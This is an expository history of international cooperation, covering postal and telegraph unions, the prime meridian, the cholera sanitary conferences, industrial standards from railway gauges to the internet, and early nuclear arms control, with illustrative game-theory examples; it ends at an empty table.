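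Under a rule that became known as retained postage, each country kept all the money it collected and delivered incoming letters without asking for a share. Suppose people in Switzerland send 1,000 letters to Italy and receive 900 back, all at 25 centimes. If the two countries split every charge equally, Switzerland collects 250 francs and owes Italy 125, while Italy collects 225 and owes Switzerland 112.50. Clerks have to count 1,900 letters so that Switzerland can pay Italy the difference of 12.50 francs. With retained postage, nobody has to count the letters, and Italy gives up the 12.50. The rule worked well as long as most letters got a reply. A country that received far more mail than it sent had to deliver the difference at its own expense, and the union didn't introduce a general payment for this until 1969.

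Countries in the middle of a route carried letters without selling the stamps, so the sending country paid them 2 francs per kilogram of letters, which is 3 centimes for a 15-gram letter. The rate doubled if the mail crossed more than 750 km of one country's territory. To avoid constant counting, the members weighed the transit mail for two weeks and used the result until somebody asked for a new count.

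The members of the General Postal Union shared the cost of a central office, which published information, helped with the accounts and gave opinions on disputes if the parties asked. If a dispute continued, each side chose a member country with no interest in it to act as arbitrator. Congresses met at least every three years, and each country had one vote. A country could leave on a year's notice. The treaty contained no fines and hardly needed them, because a country that left would have had to make new arrangements with all the others. So many countries joined that in 1878 the members renamed the organization the Universal Postal Union.

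### Measures and time

In May 1875, seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in Paris. They agreed to pay jointly for the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which kept the reference metre and kilogram and compared national copies with them. Members did not have to use metric units at home, and shops in the United States, an original signatory, still sell food by the pound.

Standard time began without a treaty. In the early 1880s North American railways used about fifty different times, usually the local time of a large city on the line, and travellers might have to reset their watches when they changed trains. On 18 November 1883 the companies switched to a few broad time zones, set an hour apart and based on the time at Greenwich in London. No law required this. William F. Allen, the secretary of a body that coordinated railway timetables, drew up the plan and persuaded the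 companies to accept it. There were few enough companies to settle the question among themselves, much as they did with the width of their tracks. Many towns then adopted railway time because people needed to catch trains. The United States Congress did not pass a law on standard time until 1918.

Congress had asked for an international conference on a prime meridian in 1882, before the railways switched to standard time. Within about two weeks of the switch, President Chester Arthur decided to send out the invitations, according to The Greenwich Meridian's *The adoption of a Prime Meridian and the International Meridian Conference*. Delegates from 25 countries met in Washington in October 1884.

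The conference's protocols show that the delegates agreed unanimously on the need for a single prime meridian, the line from which longitude and time are measured, but disagreed about where to put it. France wanted a line that favoured no country. The conference rejected this and chose Greenwich by 22 votes to one, with France and Brazil abstaining. San Domingo, now the Dominican Republic, voted against. Its delegate explained that his country had no stake in Greenwich and had sided with France out of fairness.

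Greenwich had a large advantage before the vote because more than two-thirds of ships already used it, according to the hobby site Postcard History. Choosing it would have meant new charts for about thirty of every hundred ships. France's proposal for a neutral meridian treated countries more equally, but all hundred ships would have had to change their charts.

The delegates settled much less about everyday timekeeping. They proposed a universal day, starting at midnight in Greenwich, that people could use wherever they found it useful but that should not interfere with local time. Richard Strachey, a British delegate, suggested that local times should differ from Greenwich by multiples of ten minutes. He withdrew the idea when he could not find wording that suited everybody, so the conference did not create the world's time zones.

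The resolutions of the 1884 International Meridian Conference were not binding. In January 1888, President Grover Cleveland was still recommending in a *Special Message* that the United States approve them. Countries adopted Greenwich one at a time over several decades, as each found that its neighbours, railways or ships already used it. France held out until 1911, when it defined its legal time as Paris time less 9 minutes and 21 seconds, which is Greenwich time, though the law did not mention Greenwich.

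### The sanitary conferences

Cholera, which can kill a healthy person within a day, spread from India in several waves after 1817 and reached Europe and North America in the second. Mediterranean ports quarantined ships and passengers for periods that varied from port to port. In 1851 European governments met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference, hoping to agree on common rules. Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy* quotes the conference's president, who wanted to help Mediterranean trade and shipping "while at the same time safeguarding the public health". The delegates talked for almost six months without reaching a general commitment.

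Contagionists believed that travellers carried cholera, which would make quarantine reasonable. Anticontagionists blamed local conditions such as dirt and bad air. If they were right, a port gained nothing by holding ships and would do better to clean its streets. Both sides could cite earlier epidemics. *Cholera, quarantine and the English preventive system, 1850-1895* points out that quarantine had plainly failed to stop the first two waves, yet most European countries still favoured it.

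They also disagreed about who should pay. Huber (2020), in *Pandemics and the politics of difference*, shows that the conferences aimed more to keep cholera out of Europe without slowing European trade than to eradicate it. Britain, which ruled India, blocked serious intervention there. The conferences therefore focused on the Ottoman Empire and Egypt, where ships and pilgrims from Asia entered the Mediterranean. European delegates designed the controls, and the Ottoman and Egyptian governments paid for most of them.

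Quarantine fell most heavily on Muslim pilgrims returning from Mecca. About 15,000 pilgrims had died of cholera in 1865, and steamships now brought the survivors of an outbreak home much faster than caravans and sailing boats had. In 1877 a quarantine station with room for 6,000 people opened at al-Tur, on the Gulf of Suez. Guards kept pilgrims behind wire fences three metres high until at least fifteen days after the last case. Pilgrims had to pay for their stay and complained of brackish water and too few tents. One Egyptian traveller found a decaying corpse in a tent. The army put down a revolt in the station's first year. In 1893 the camp held more than 12,000 people, and five more ships were about to arrive.

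The first binding convention was agreed at a conference in Venice in 1892. It dealt mainly with the Suez Canal, which British ships used more than any others. A ship suspected of carrying cholera could now go straight through if it had a doctor and a disinfecting stove on board and nobody went ashore. Soldiers patrolled the banks. The ship then telegraphed ahead to every port on its route, and any of them could refuse to let it land. A conference in Dresden followed in 1893, and a convention signed in Paris in December 1903 replaced much of what had been agreed earlier. *Early International Health Efforts* notes that the 1903 conference also agreed to create a permanent health bureau, which later opened in Paris.

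Some of those who had to carry out the rules thought little of them. Armand Ruffer, who headed Egypt's quarantine board, wrote that gentlemen "sitting comfortably in Venice" had no idea what it took to disinfect thousands of people. The Ottoman delegate said nothing throughout the 1894 conference, then told his British colleague that he had been furious to hear other countries legislate for an independent empire.

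### Did agreement have to wait for science?

In a 1989 chapter on public health, the economist Richard Cooper drew on this history to argue that governments will not pay for a joint policy while they disagree about whether it works, so an agreement on cholera had to wait until scientists agreed on how it spread. But in *International policy coordination*, he counts health standards and the post among the many kinds of cooperation that work so well that hardly anyone notices them.

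The dates partly support his argument. In 1883 and 1884 the German doctor Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes cholera, working first in Egypt and then in India. Much of the scientific world accepted his findings, and the Venice convention followed eight years later, after four decades of failure. Better knowledge also made cooperation less burdensome, because doctors could disinfect a ship or isolate a patient instead of holding everybody for weeks.

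Other parts of the record suggest that scientific disagreement was not the only obstacle. In 1859 the organisers invited only diplomats, so that doctors could not hold up the talks with long speeches about the causes of disease, but the talks still produced no lasting agreement. A report to the 1866 conference already described cholera as travelling at the speed of steamships and railways, but no convention followed. In 1885, after Koch's discovery, Britain withdrew from the discussions. Huber finds that it was unwilling to compromise on its anticontagionist position even in the 1890s.

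British trade explains much of this. Suppose an epidemic would cost any country 100, and scientists see a 5% chance that quarantine will prevent one. Quarantine is then worth 5. A country with few ships, which loses 2 from the delays, will support it, while Britain, which loses 10, will oppose it on the same evidence. Britain would agree if research raised the estimated chance above 10%, or if somebody found a measure that cost it less than 5. The Venice rules lowered the cost to Britain by letting well-equipped steamships through the canal with little delay, which didn't require countries to agree about bacteria.

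Commercial interests also influenced the science. According to Huber, Britain pressed the anticontagionist case in line with its political and commercial interests, and even prevented bacteriological research in India. Scientific consensus therefore depended partly on the governments themselves, since one that expected to lose from an agreement could help to delay the evidence for it.

British power helps to explain the terms of the agreement, including why warships were exempt and why Egypt had to build camps for pilgrims while India escaped outside control. It cannot explain the date, because Britain was the leading naval and trading power in 1851 as well as in 1892. A sense of crisis does not explain the date either. The disaster of 1865 led to a conference but no convention, and Hamburg's severe epidemic of 1892 broke out some months after the delegates had left Venice, though it may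 have hurried the talks in Dresden.

Cooper is probably right that scientific agreement helped, and the broad convention of 1903 is hard to imagine without it. But scientific agreement is unconvincing as the only missing condition, since Britain resisted for years after Koch's discovery before accepting terms that protected its shipping. One case cannot show how much each cause contributed, especially as Britain also occupied Egypt in 1882, shortly before Koch arrived there.

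### Who promoted the unions

The political scientist Craig Murphy (1994) argues more broadly in *International Organization and Industrial Change* that the new industries needed markets larger than a single country, and that the unions supplied the communications and common rules that made such markets possible. In his account, officials, engineers and reformers, rather than industrialists, usually designed the unions, and monarchs or governments seeking prestige hosted the conferences. Many unions began as experiments and lasted if enough people came to depend on them.

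Much of the evidence fits Murphy's account. Prussia took the lead in telegraph treaties partly because its manufacturers wanted better communications with Westphalia, which was separated from the rest of Prussia by other states' territory. Von Stephan was a postal official, and the Swiss government hosted his conference. Sandford Fleming, who had built railways in Canada and campaigned for a universal time, was in the British delegation in Washington. Murphy points out that the unions were useful and also identifies the people who promoted each scheme.

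His account is weaker on why some agreements took so much longer than others. Industrial growth created a demand for international rules, but it did not settle who would pay for them. Governments wanted the telegraph for their own purposes as well as for industry's, so they gave their own messages priority at Oderberg. In the sanitary conferences, the growth of trade made common rules more valuable by spreading cholera faster, but it also increased the number of shipowners who would lose money if their vessels had to wait.

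### The First World War

Nearly all the states that went to war in 1914 belonged to the same international technical unions. On 5 August, the day after Britain entered the war, a British ship cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. The postal union had to postpone its 1914 Madrid congress until 1920.

The organisations outlasted the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires. The telegraph union, now the ITU, still exists, as do the postal union and the bureau of weights and measures. States had revised the 1903 sanitary convention in January 1912, and Britain printed the new text in its treaty series after the war (FCDO, 1921). A later *International Sanitary Convention* revised it again and added rules on typhus and smallpox. *International health work the beginnings* (2011) traces the World Health Organization back through the League of Nations Health Organisation to the sanitary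 conferences.

The postal and telegraph unions could not stop the war because their members had agreed only to carry each other's letters and telegrams. They had promised nothing about armies or territory, and no government that believed its survival was at stake would give way to keep its postal service running. Austria-Hungary and Serbia had both signed the postal treaty of 1874, but Austria-Hungary still declared war on Serbia, by telegram, on 28 July 1914. The unions survived the war for much the same reason, since the exchange of letters and telegrams that they covered cost little and was useful again after 1918.

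## Voluntary standards bodies, from railway gauges to the internet

Governments created the telegraph and postal unions by treaty, but most technical standards come from private bodies that cannot make anyone use them. A standard is a shared specification, such as the distance between railway rails or the size of a shipping container, that lets independently made things work together. Companies usually gain by using the same standard, but each would prefer that everyone adopt its own.

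Suppose two shipping lines serve the same ports. A has built 24-foot containers and B has built 35-foot ones.

| | B uses 24-foot boxes | B uses 35-foot boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses 24-foot boxes** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses 35-foot boxes** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Once both lines use the same container size, neither gains by changing, as in any matching problem. But they prefer different sizes. If both use A's size, A gets 3 and B, which has to replace its containers, gets 1. If both use B's size, these payoffs are reversed. If both hold out, they get nothing. B does better by giving way only if it thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that A will hold out, so each line has a reason to look stubborn. If the winner paid the loser 1, both would end up with 2, and a compromise size might have the same result.

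### The southern railways change gauge

Early American railways served local needs, and each company's chief engineer chose its gauge, the distance between the rails. By the early 1880s most of the country used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but most southern railways used 5 feet. Where the two gauges met, workers hoisted each wagon and swapped its wheels. This took a few minutes per wagon, but trains had to queue, and wagons on mismatched wheels ran slowly and could tip over on curves. One railway spent $33,355 on these transfers in 1885, equal to 21% of its net income.

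Nobody seriously disputed which gauge would win, since at least 95% of the track in other regions was already compatible with it. The difficulty for the southern companies was having to convert their track together. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Daniel Gross, 2019) explains this with a model of two railways in a line, one at the edge of the South and one in the interior.

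In an example with invented numbers, each change of wheels costs 1 per wagonload. Every year, 4 wagonloads from the North stop on the border railway and 20 continue to the interior. The two companies split the cost of changing wheels for those 20 equally. Converting its own track would cost each company 8 a year.

| | Interior railway converts | Interior railway does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Border railway converts** | 6, 2 | −4, 0 |
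| **Border railway does not** | −10, −18 | 0, 0 |

If only the border railway converts, it saves 4 on its local traffic, but the other 20 wagonloads still have to change wheels further down the line. If only the interior railway converts, those wagonloads have to change wheels twice. This is an assurance problem, because both companies gain by converting together, but the interior railway should convert only if it is at least 90% sure that its neighbour will.

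The southern companies already had an organisation that could provide the assurance, a cartel called the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which they had formed in 1875 after a series of price wars. It fixed freight rates, divided traffic among its members, audited their accounts and held a fifth of their revenue as a deposit. Members agreed in July 1885 to change gauge, and the following February they set the date. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, which the Pennsylvania Railroad used and which was close enough to the standard gauge for standard trains to run on it.

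Crews prepared the track and converted some of the locomotives and wagons in advance. Trains stopped on the evening of 30 May 1886. Over the next 36 hours, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track, and by the evening of 1 June traffic was running again. The share of southern track that standard trains could use rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887. The work cost at least $1.2 million, according to Gross's estimate.

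Gross measured the effects using the cartel's records of freight on 52 routes from northern ports to inland southern cities. Steamships had never faced the break in gauge, so he could compare them with railways before and after the change. Changing wheels cost the same however far a wagon was going, so the conversion should have mattered most on short routes. On the shortest quarter of routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter it fell from 23% to 19%, which could be chance. For the shortest route, about 500 miles, Gross estimates that rail traffic rose by 50% and steamship traffic fell by 30%.

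Customers gained much less. The cartel left almost all its freight rates unchanged, and total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. That comparison cannot detect growth that was equal on both, however, and the records stop in 1890. Investors evidently expected the railways to keep the savings. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than would be expected from the general market's movement.

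Gross argues that the cartel gave the companies a place to agree and kept prices high enough for them to recover the cost, whereas competitors would have had to pass the savings on to customers. The first point is better supported. Two large lines between the Midwest and the South had already converted on their own, in 1881 and 1885, and Gross accepts that others might eventually have followed without a cartel. Congress prohibited such combinations in 1890, so rivals who wanted common standards needed somewhere to agree on them without also fixing prices.

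### The engineers' movement

Engineers had already begun to provide such places. After a series of steamboat explosions, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia published standards for boilers in 1836, and engineering societies later did the same for screw threads and steel rails. JoAnne Yates of the MIT Sloan School of Management and Craig Murphy describe how permanent standards bodies grew out of this work. In *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, they show that the founders argued mainly about whether to let manufacturers take part.

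In 1898 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers debated who should write standards for generators and motors. Cary Hutchinson, a professor at MIT, wanted to keep manufacturers' employees off the committee because they would favour their own firms. Arthur Kennelly, a consultant, replied that excluding them would be like "playing Hamlet with Hamlet left out". The institute appointed two professors, two engineers from General Electric, and two from power companies that bought these machines.

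Standards for steel rails caused more trouble. Railways complained that steelmakers dominated the American committee and that its specifications were too lenient. The committee's chairman answered that the steelmakers came to meetings, while the other engineers were too busy to attend. In 1902 the group became the independent American Society for Testing Materials. Its rules stopped producers from outnumbering buyers and independent experts combined. Its president, Charles Dudley, worked for a railway, which helped persuade buyers that the society was fair.

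Britain formed the first national standards body, the Engineering Standards Committee, in 1901. The First World War increased the demand for common specifications, and countries on both sides, as well as neutral Switzerland, set up their own standards bodies. International bodies took longer, except in electrical engineering. Delegates from national electrical societies founded the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in London in 1906, with one vote for each national delegation.

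Charles Le Maistre, who worked for both the British committee and the IEC, brought the secretaries of seven national bodies together in 1921. They hoped to create an organisation covering all of industry, but its first version did not last. MIT Sloan attributes Le Maistre's limited role in that version to political struggles, such as the one between metric and non-metric countries. After the Second World War, the victors' standards bodies tried again, creating the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which began work in 1947. Its members are national standards bodies, and it worked closely with the IEC from the start.

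### How a committee reaches consensus

The details vary from one body to another, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. The standards body invites makers, users and people with a general interest to join a committee. In its 2010 rules, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives the usual test of balance. No group should have a majority, or more than a third of the members if the standard concerns safety.
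2. Members present test results and technical reports, and write a draft.
3. They vote on the draft, and those who vote against it give their reasons.
4. The committee answers every comment. It can accept an objection or reject it, but must explain a rejection.
5. Members revise the draft and vote again, until they have resolved the substantial objections or done all they can to resolve them.
6. The public comments on the draft, and the committee answers those comments too.
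7. The body publishes the standard, and companies decide whether to use it.

A standards body can reach consensus without unanimity. Under its 2011 procedures, an ANSI committee on radio interference from electrical equipment required the support of a majority of its voting group and two-thirds of those who voted. In 1990, 57 people had voted on one of the committee's drafts, 11 of them representing producers. Under the 2011 rule, the draft would have needed 38 votes, so the producers could not have passed or blocked it alone.

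Objections caused the same committee a lot of work. It began revising its standard in 1987, voted on eleven drafts and finished in 1991. In the next round, 2 of 28 voters objected that there was too little data to justify testing equipment on a table 40 cm high. The committee removed that option and sent it back for more study. It could have outvoted the objectors, but they were AT&T and the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, and a standard they refused to recognise would have been worth much less to everyone else.

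Voluntary adoption therefore gives a committee a practical reason to take objections seriously. Yates and Murphy go further and argue that the procedure leads members to look beyond their employers' interests. Much of their evidence comes from standards officials, who had reason to think well of their own work. In a more ambiguous letter they quote, a representative of a testing laboratory complained that a proposed rule would be a "clear economic burden", but argued mainly that it lacked technical justification. Committees that reward technical arguments also encourage members to express commercial objections in technical terms, though this still restrains members because other engineers can check a technical claim.

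### One container for ships, trains and trucks

The first modern container service began in the United States in 1956, when Malcom McLean's company, later called Sea-Land, put 33-foot boxes on a ship. The company later used 35-foot boxes, while its rival Matson used 24-foot ones. In the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018), the historian Marc Levinson explains that each company wanted the box that best suited its own cargo and routes. Some also saw an advantage in incompatibility. The New York Central Railroad hoped that customers who used its containers would be unable to switch to the Pennsylvania Railroad. The US Navy wanted a single size, whichever it was, so that it could use commercial ships in a war.

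An American committee began work on standard container sizes in 1958, and ISO set up its own committee in 1961. The Americans proposed containers 8 feet wide and up to 40 feet long. Egyedi describes in *The Standardized Container* how several European countries asked for a width of 2,500 mm instead of 2,438 mm (8 feet), because their roads allowed it and they did not want to waste the space. The United States, Britain and Japan would accept this only if no container was longer than 30 feet. The Europeans expected cargo to grow and wanted the 40-foot container, so they accepted the 8-foot width.

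Sea-Land and Matson together handled 70% of American container traffic in 1965, but neither company's container size became a standard. Both lobbied against the standard sizes, and Congress changed the law so that the government could not favour those sizes. Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box* reports that Sea-Land later had to convert some of its ships.

The committees also had to agree on the fittings at the corners of the box, which let cranes lift it and lock it to the box below. Sea-Land's design worked well, but the company had patented it. Keith Tantlinger, who invented the design, had left Sea-Land and was leading the American discussions on fittings. He asked the company to release the patent, and in January 1963 it did. Sea-Land probably had something to gain, since its containers would be more useful if every port could lift them.

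Even a free design took years to standardize. Egyedi reports that the ISO committee unanimously accepted a modified version in 1965. But in *The Impact of Container Standards on Integrated Transportation*, Fred Muller (1967), the chief American delegate, described a continuing dispute in which other members now wanted fittings strong enough to lift a fully loaded 40-foot container by its bottom corners at an angle. ANSI (2011) dates ISO's approval of a version of Tantlinger's design to June 1967. ISO published the main container sizes in February 1968.

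### What containers did for trade

Between 1965 and 1970–71, the cargo that a British or European dockworker could handle in an hour rose from 1.7 tons to 30, and the journey between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) takes these figures from McKinsey, a consulting firm, and tries to measure how much containers increased trade.

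The study covers 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, of which 122 began to use containers between 1966 and 1983. It compares the growth of trade between pairs of countries that both had container ports or railway terminals with that of pairs that did not yet have them. It estimates that after fifteen years containers had raised trade by 1,240% among rich countries and by 900% among all countries.

The estimated increase of 1,240% would multiply trade by more than thirteen, whereas total world trade grew about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the estimate comes from separate flows of individual products, but the estimate is large enough to doubt. Countries chose when to build container ports, and those that expected their trade to grow may have built them first. In the full sample, trade was already growing at different rates before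 containers arrived. The estimate has also changed a great deal between drafts. In an earlier version, Bernhofen and colleagues put the effect among rich countries at about 700% over twenty years.

The second method compares products, using a list German engineers made in 1968 of goods suitable for containers. When two countries both used containers, their trade in these goods grew 17.4% more than their trade in other goods among rich countries, and 14.1% more worldwide. This is better evidence that containers caused the growth, because trade in the two groups of products had been growing at more similar rates beforehand. But these estimates may be too low, since some goods that were unsuitable for containers in 1968, such as fresh food, became suitable later, and faster ports may have helped other cargo too.

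The evidence therefore supports a real effect, but its size is very uncertain. It also doesn't separate the effect of the standard from that of containers themselves. International container services began in 1966, just as ISO was finishing its work, so the figures cannot show how much trade would have grown if containers had come in several incompatible sizes.

### The network that governments preferred

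In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. ISO and other official bodies began developing a complete set of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Russell (2013) writes in *The Internet That Wasn't* that if OSI had gone to plan, today's internet would never have appeared. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) reports that almost all governments supported OSI and opposed the internet, which they regarded as non-standard American technology.

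The internet used TCP/IP, a set of rules for dividing data into packets and delivering them across different networks. The US Defense Department paid for its development and moved its research network, the ARPANET, to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. The University of California, Berkeley, then distributed TCP/IP with a version of the Unix operating system that many universities already used. These universities could install working software and reach other people immediately, while the OSI committees were still negotiating many details. Anyone could read the internet's technical documents for free, but ISO charged for its standards.

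This early lead mattered because of network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose 900 universities use network A and 100 use network B, whose better design makes each connection worth 2 instead of 1. A newcomer gets a value of 900 from A and 200 from B. B becomes the better choice only when it has more than a third of the 1,000 universities. Noel Chiappa (2013) wrote in a mailing-list reply to Russell's article that the article gave too much weight to the standards process and that TCP/IP's existing users were a major reason OSI failed.

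Differences in procedure nevertheless affected how soon people could use the results. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, has no members, and anyone can join its discussions. The chair of a working group decides when there is "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people to hum for the option they prefer, and does not have to answer every objection. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's architects, summed up the IETF's approach as "rough consensus and running code".

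Running code meant that engineers built and tested a design instead of only describing it. Building a working program can expose gaps in a specification that a committee has missed. It also discourages the common practice of settling disputes by letting everyone keep their preferred option. OSI's committees often did this by adding options to the standard. A standard with five yes-or-no options has 32 possible versions, and two products can both comply with it and still be unable to communicate.

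The internet's leaders also found that they could not impose a choice. In 1992 its architecture board chose an OSI protocol to replace part of TCP/IP, which was running short of addresses. Dave Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, disputes Russell's account. He thinks the protocol had a reasonable chance of winning an open comparison, but the board chose it before the engineers had finished evaluating the alternatives. The engineers, already frustrated with how the board used its authority, soon took away its power to approve standards.

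Government support, as well as volunteer work, helped TCP/IP prevail over OSI. American public money paid for TCP/IP and the early networks, and the Defense Department ordered the ARPANET to switch to it. But from 1990 the US government required OSI in many of its own purchases, with little effect. Official support was much more effective when it gave people a network they could join than when it endorsed one that few others used.

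### Lock-in and its critics

A head start can also preserve a poor standard. In an influential 1985 article, the economist Paul David argued that typists and employers had kept the nineteenth-century QWERTY keyboard layout even though a later one, designed by August Dvorak, was faster. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them.

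This is an example of path dependence, in which early and perhaps accidental events have lasting effects. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extends the idea to institutions. People follow a convention partly because they remember others following it. An organisation's methods of communication resemble durable equipment, which is costly to replace. The parts of a complex organisation also have to fit together, so changing one may require changing others.

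In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard story. They found that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout, a US Navy study from the Second World War, was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A government study in 1956 had found no good reason to retrain typists. They also argued that an inferior standard is a failure only if the gains from replacing it could exceed the cost of switching.

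In the network example, moving all 1,000 universities from A to B would raise each one's benefit from about 1,000 to 2,000. If the move costs each university 1,500, they are right to stay, but if it costs 500, they are stuck in a worse arrangement because nobody wants to go first. Critics of the lock-in theory doubt that users often get stuck this way, since a company that owns the better product can profit by subsidising early users.

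Containers look more like the first. The standard box is too narrow for two rows of standard pallets, which makes it awkward for European road and rail freight. In 1991 an ISO committee drafted a standard for a wider box, 49 feet long. Egyedi describes a worldwide survey that found the wider box's advantages too small to justify new ships, cranes and railway wagons, and the committee dropped the proposal. Similarly, Gross notes that railway experts tend to prefer a gauge wider than 4 feet 8½ inches. The southern railways may have adopted a technically worse gauge in 1886, but it connected them to the rest of the country.

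Their conversion also shows that people can leave an established standard if few enough owners have to agree on a date for the switch. Millions of typists have no organisation to set such a date, and retraining them one at a time does not change the keyboards in other people's offices.

### Speed and balance

By the late 1980s many computer companies thought the traditional bodies were too slow and had begun to form consortia, private groups that each wrote standards for a particular commercial need. Five large European computer manufacturers, for example, founded X/Open in 1984 to standardise Unix. Consortia could move faster because they chose partners with similar interests, and membership fees kept many small firms out. ISO and the IEC responded with a quicker type of publication that can be based on agreement within such a group, without requiring the usual balance of interests.

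The newer bodies are also easier for large firms to dominate. The IETF has no rule requiring balanced participation, so a company could in principle fill a working group with its own employees. Patents can give a firm more power. Sea-Land let everyone use its corner fitting for free, but most consortia and many traditional bodies now accept patented technology if the owner offers licences on reasonable terms.

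Even where no company has a majority, some have more influence than others. In 2014 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages, had about 400 members, only four of which made web browsers. Other members felt that these four had the real power, because a standard that browsers did not support was useless. The browser makers complained that the search for consensus let everyone else overrule them. Some of them had already set up a separate group, WHATWG, in which the editor of each standard, who usually works for a browser company, decides which suggestions to accept.

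Yates and Murphy fear that these changes will harm the public. They show clearly that the procedures have become less balanced, but they do not compare the resulting standards. The public also benefits from speed and wide use. The World Wide Web Consortium lets anyone use its standards without paying royalties, and the IETF's work helped build a network open to billions of people.

Balance matters most when the people at risk do not choose the product. A railway company that finds a steel standard too lenient can write a stricter one into its contracts, but a steamboat passenger in the 1830s could not inspect the boiler. The Franklin Institute's boiler standards were voluntary for sixteen years, until they became law in 1852.

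## Nuclear, biological and chemical arms control since 1945

A state that keeps an arms agreement while its rival cheats may lose a war, a greater risk than the lost traffic faced by a railway that kept the wrong gauge. Governments have therefore agreed on few limits to their weapons, although arms races are expensive. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that world military spending was $2.9 trillion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output (SIPRI 2026). Two rivals that both halved their military spending could often save money without changing the balance of power between them.

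An arms race resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The threat to resume arming deters cheating only if the other side detects it soon enough.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal studied how to stop others from building them. In their report, quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, they saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what a government intended. The advisers proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous plants, so that any such plant under national control would be proof of cheating.

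Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Under his proposal, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come before controls. According to a telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones.

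At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko was still objecting to the loss of the veto, according to the press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes it as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

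Each side's plan left the other exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet project had stopped. Hume's two farmers had the same difficulty, since whoever helped first had to rely on a promise. But better sequencing might not have been enough. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin followed the talks carefully, but he pressed on with the bomb throughout.

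### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Later agreements succeeded partly because they covered less. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. They disagreed about how to check for underground tests, which shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections of suspicious sites a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments, for example by collecting radioactive dust from the air.

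The test ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because both superpowers went on testing underground. France and China refused to sign and continued to test in the atmosphere for years. Governments negotiated a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 called for a larger sacrifice from most countries. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants. In exchange they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had already tested a bomb promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

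For many countries, deciding whether to build nuclear weapons was closer to an assurance problem than to a prisoner's dilemma. A government that doesn't want the expense of a bomb may still build one if it expects its neighbour to, and inspections of both countries' plants can remove that fear. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Kennedy's figure wasn't a careful forecast, however, and American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build their own.

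The bargain had two weaknesses. The inspectors mostly visited plants that governments had declared, so Iraq, a member, hid much of its nuclear programme until the Gulf War of 1991. The five nuclear powers also had no deadline for keeping their own promise and no inspectors to check that they did.

### What inspectors can give away

A state could remove the fear that it is secretly cheating on an arms control agreement by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors also see things that would help an enemy. Inspectors who check that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

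An agreement must therefore give a rival a good enough chance of catching cheating, without revealing information so useful that the rival would rather exploit it than keep the agreement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to a state and cheating undetected is worth 25. If the rival catches the state cheating, the agreement ends and the state gets nothing. The state will comply if the chance of detection is at least 60%, because a 40% chance of getting away with cheating is worth only 10 on average. Satellites and spies offer only a 40% chance of detection, so the rival wants inspectors. Visits to a few agreed sites would raise the chance to 70%, and visits anywhere at any time would raise it to 95%.

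The rival gains 8 from the agreement. If it learns enough from visits to the agreed sites to gain 5 by attacking or by building better weapons, it will keep the agreement. If unrestricted visits would let it gain 12, it will break the agreement, and the inspected state, foreseeing this, will keep the inspectors out. Limiting the visits therefore makes an agreement possible. But if even the limited visits let the rival gain 9, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

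| Can the rival catch cheating without inspectors? | How much would inspectors give away? | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
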